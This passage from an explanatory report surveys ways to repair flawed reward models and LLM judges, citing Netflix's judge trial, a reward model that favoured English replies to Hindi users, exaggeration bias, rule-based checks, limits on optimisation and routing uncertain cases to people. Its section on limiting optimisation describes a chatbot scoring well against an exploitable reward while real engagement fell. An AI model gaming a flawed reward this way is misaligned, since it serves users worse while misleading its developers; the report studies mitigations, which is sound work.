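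The judge stayed within the margin throughout a five-week trial, including on new titles, so the automatic retuning that follows an alert never ran on live traffic. Reviewers still found problems that did not show up in the agreement measures, such as comparisons between stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural contexts. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a summary of the Netflix Technology Blog's post of 14 October 2026, adds that some explanations met a criterion with a single empty adjective, such as "exciting". When a pattern recurred, Netflix revised the guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

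The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for another recommendation system, where people periodically check an automatic judge and realign it when needed.

### Fixing a failed slice

New training data can help when a reward model has seen too few examples of a problem. Nie and colleagues found that their reward model favoured English replies to users writing in Hindi. They added preference pairs to correct this and trained the chatbot on examples of the failure. On a hard test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, though the results do not show how much each change contributed.

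Other biases are harder to remove. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated version was the worse one, but this reduced conflicts with the human majority only from 39.4% to 32.5%. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits a reward model without retraining it and selects which features to correct for each dataset, but only from a predefined list.

**A rule-based check** is better when a program can recognise the defect, as with *CogEvol*'s browser test. Nie and colleagues used one to remove overused phrases and fix formatting in their training data, which cut repetitive phrases in live conversations by 60%. According to FORSMILE, Netflix added rules outside its judge, such as excluding certain kinds of title from comparisons. Rules are harder to write for open-ended qualities. Tian and colleagues discuss formal rules as an alternative to learned robot rewards, but note that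 they have been hard to extend to the full complexity of the real world.

**Limiting optimisation** reduces the damage while the reward model remains flawed. One of Meta's chatbot versions beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a live test, a measure of engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now aim to keep these win rates below 65%, a rule of thumb based mainly on that one failure. A KL penalty or a cap on N also limits optimisation, but as *Controllable AI* points out, a KL penalty does not repair an outdated or exploitable reward.

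**Sending cases to people** works best when the reward model is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. Shivaram and Kale (2026), in *Structure, Uncertainty, and the Flywheel*, report that sending uncertain cases to people caught as many as 69% of mistakes in a shopping assistant, with 25% of cases reviewed. Reviewing a random 25% would catch about 25% of mistakes. This method misses errors the model makes confidently, and it is too slow for reinforcement learning that scores every new response. It is more practical for filtering data or checking outputs before release.
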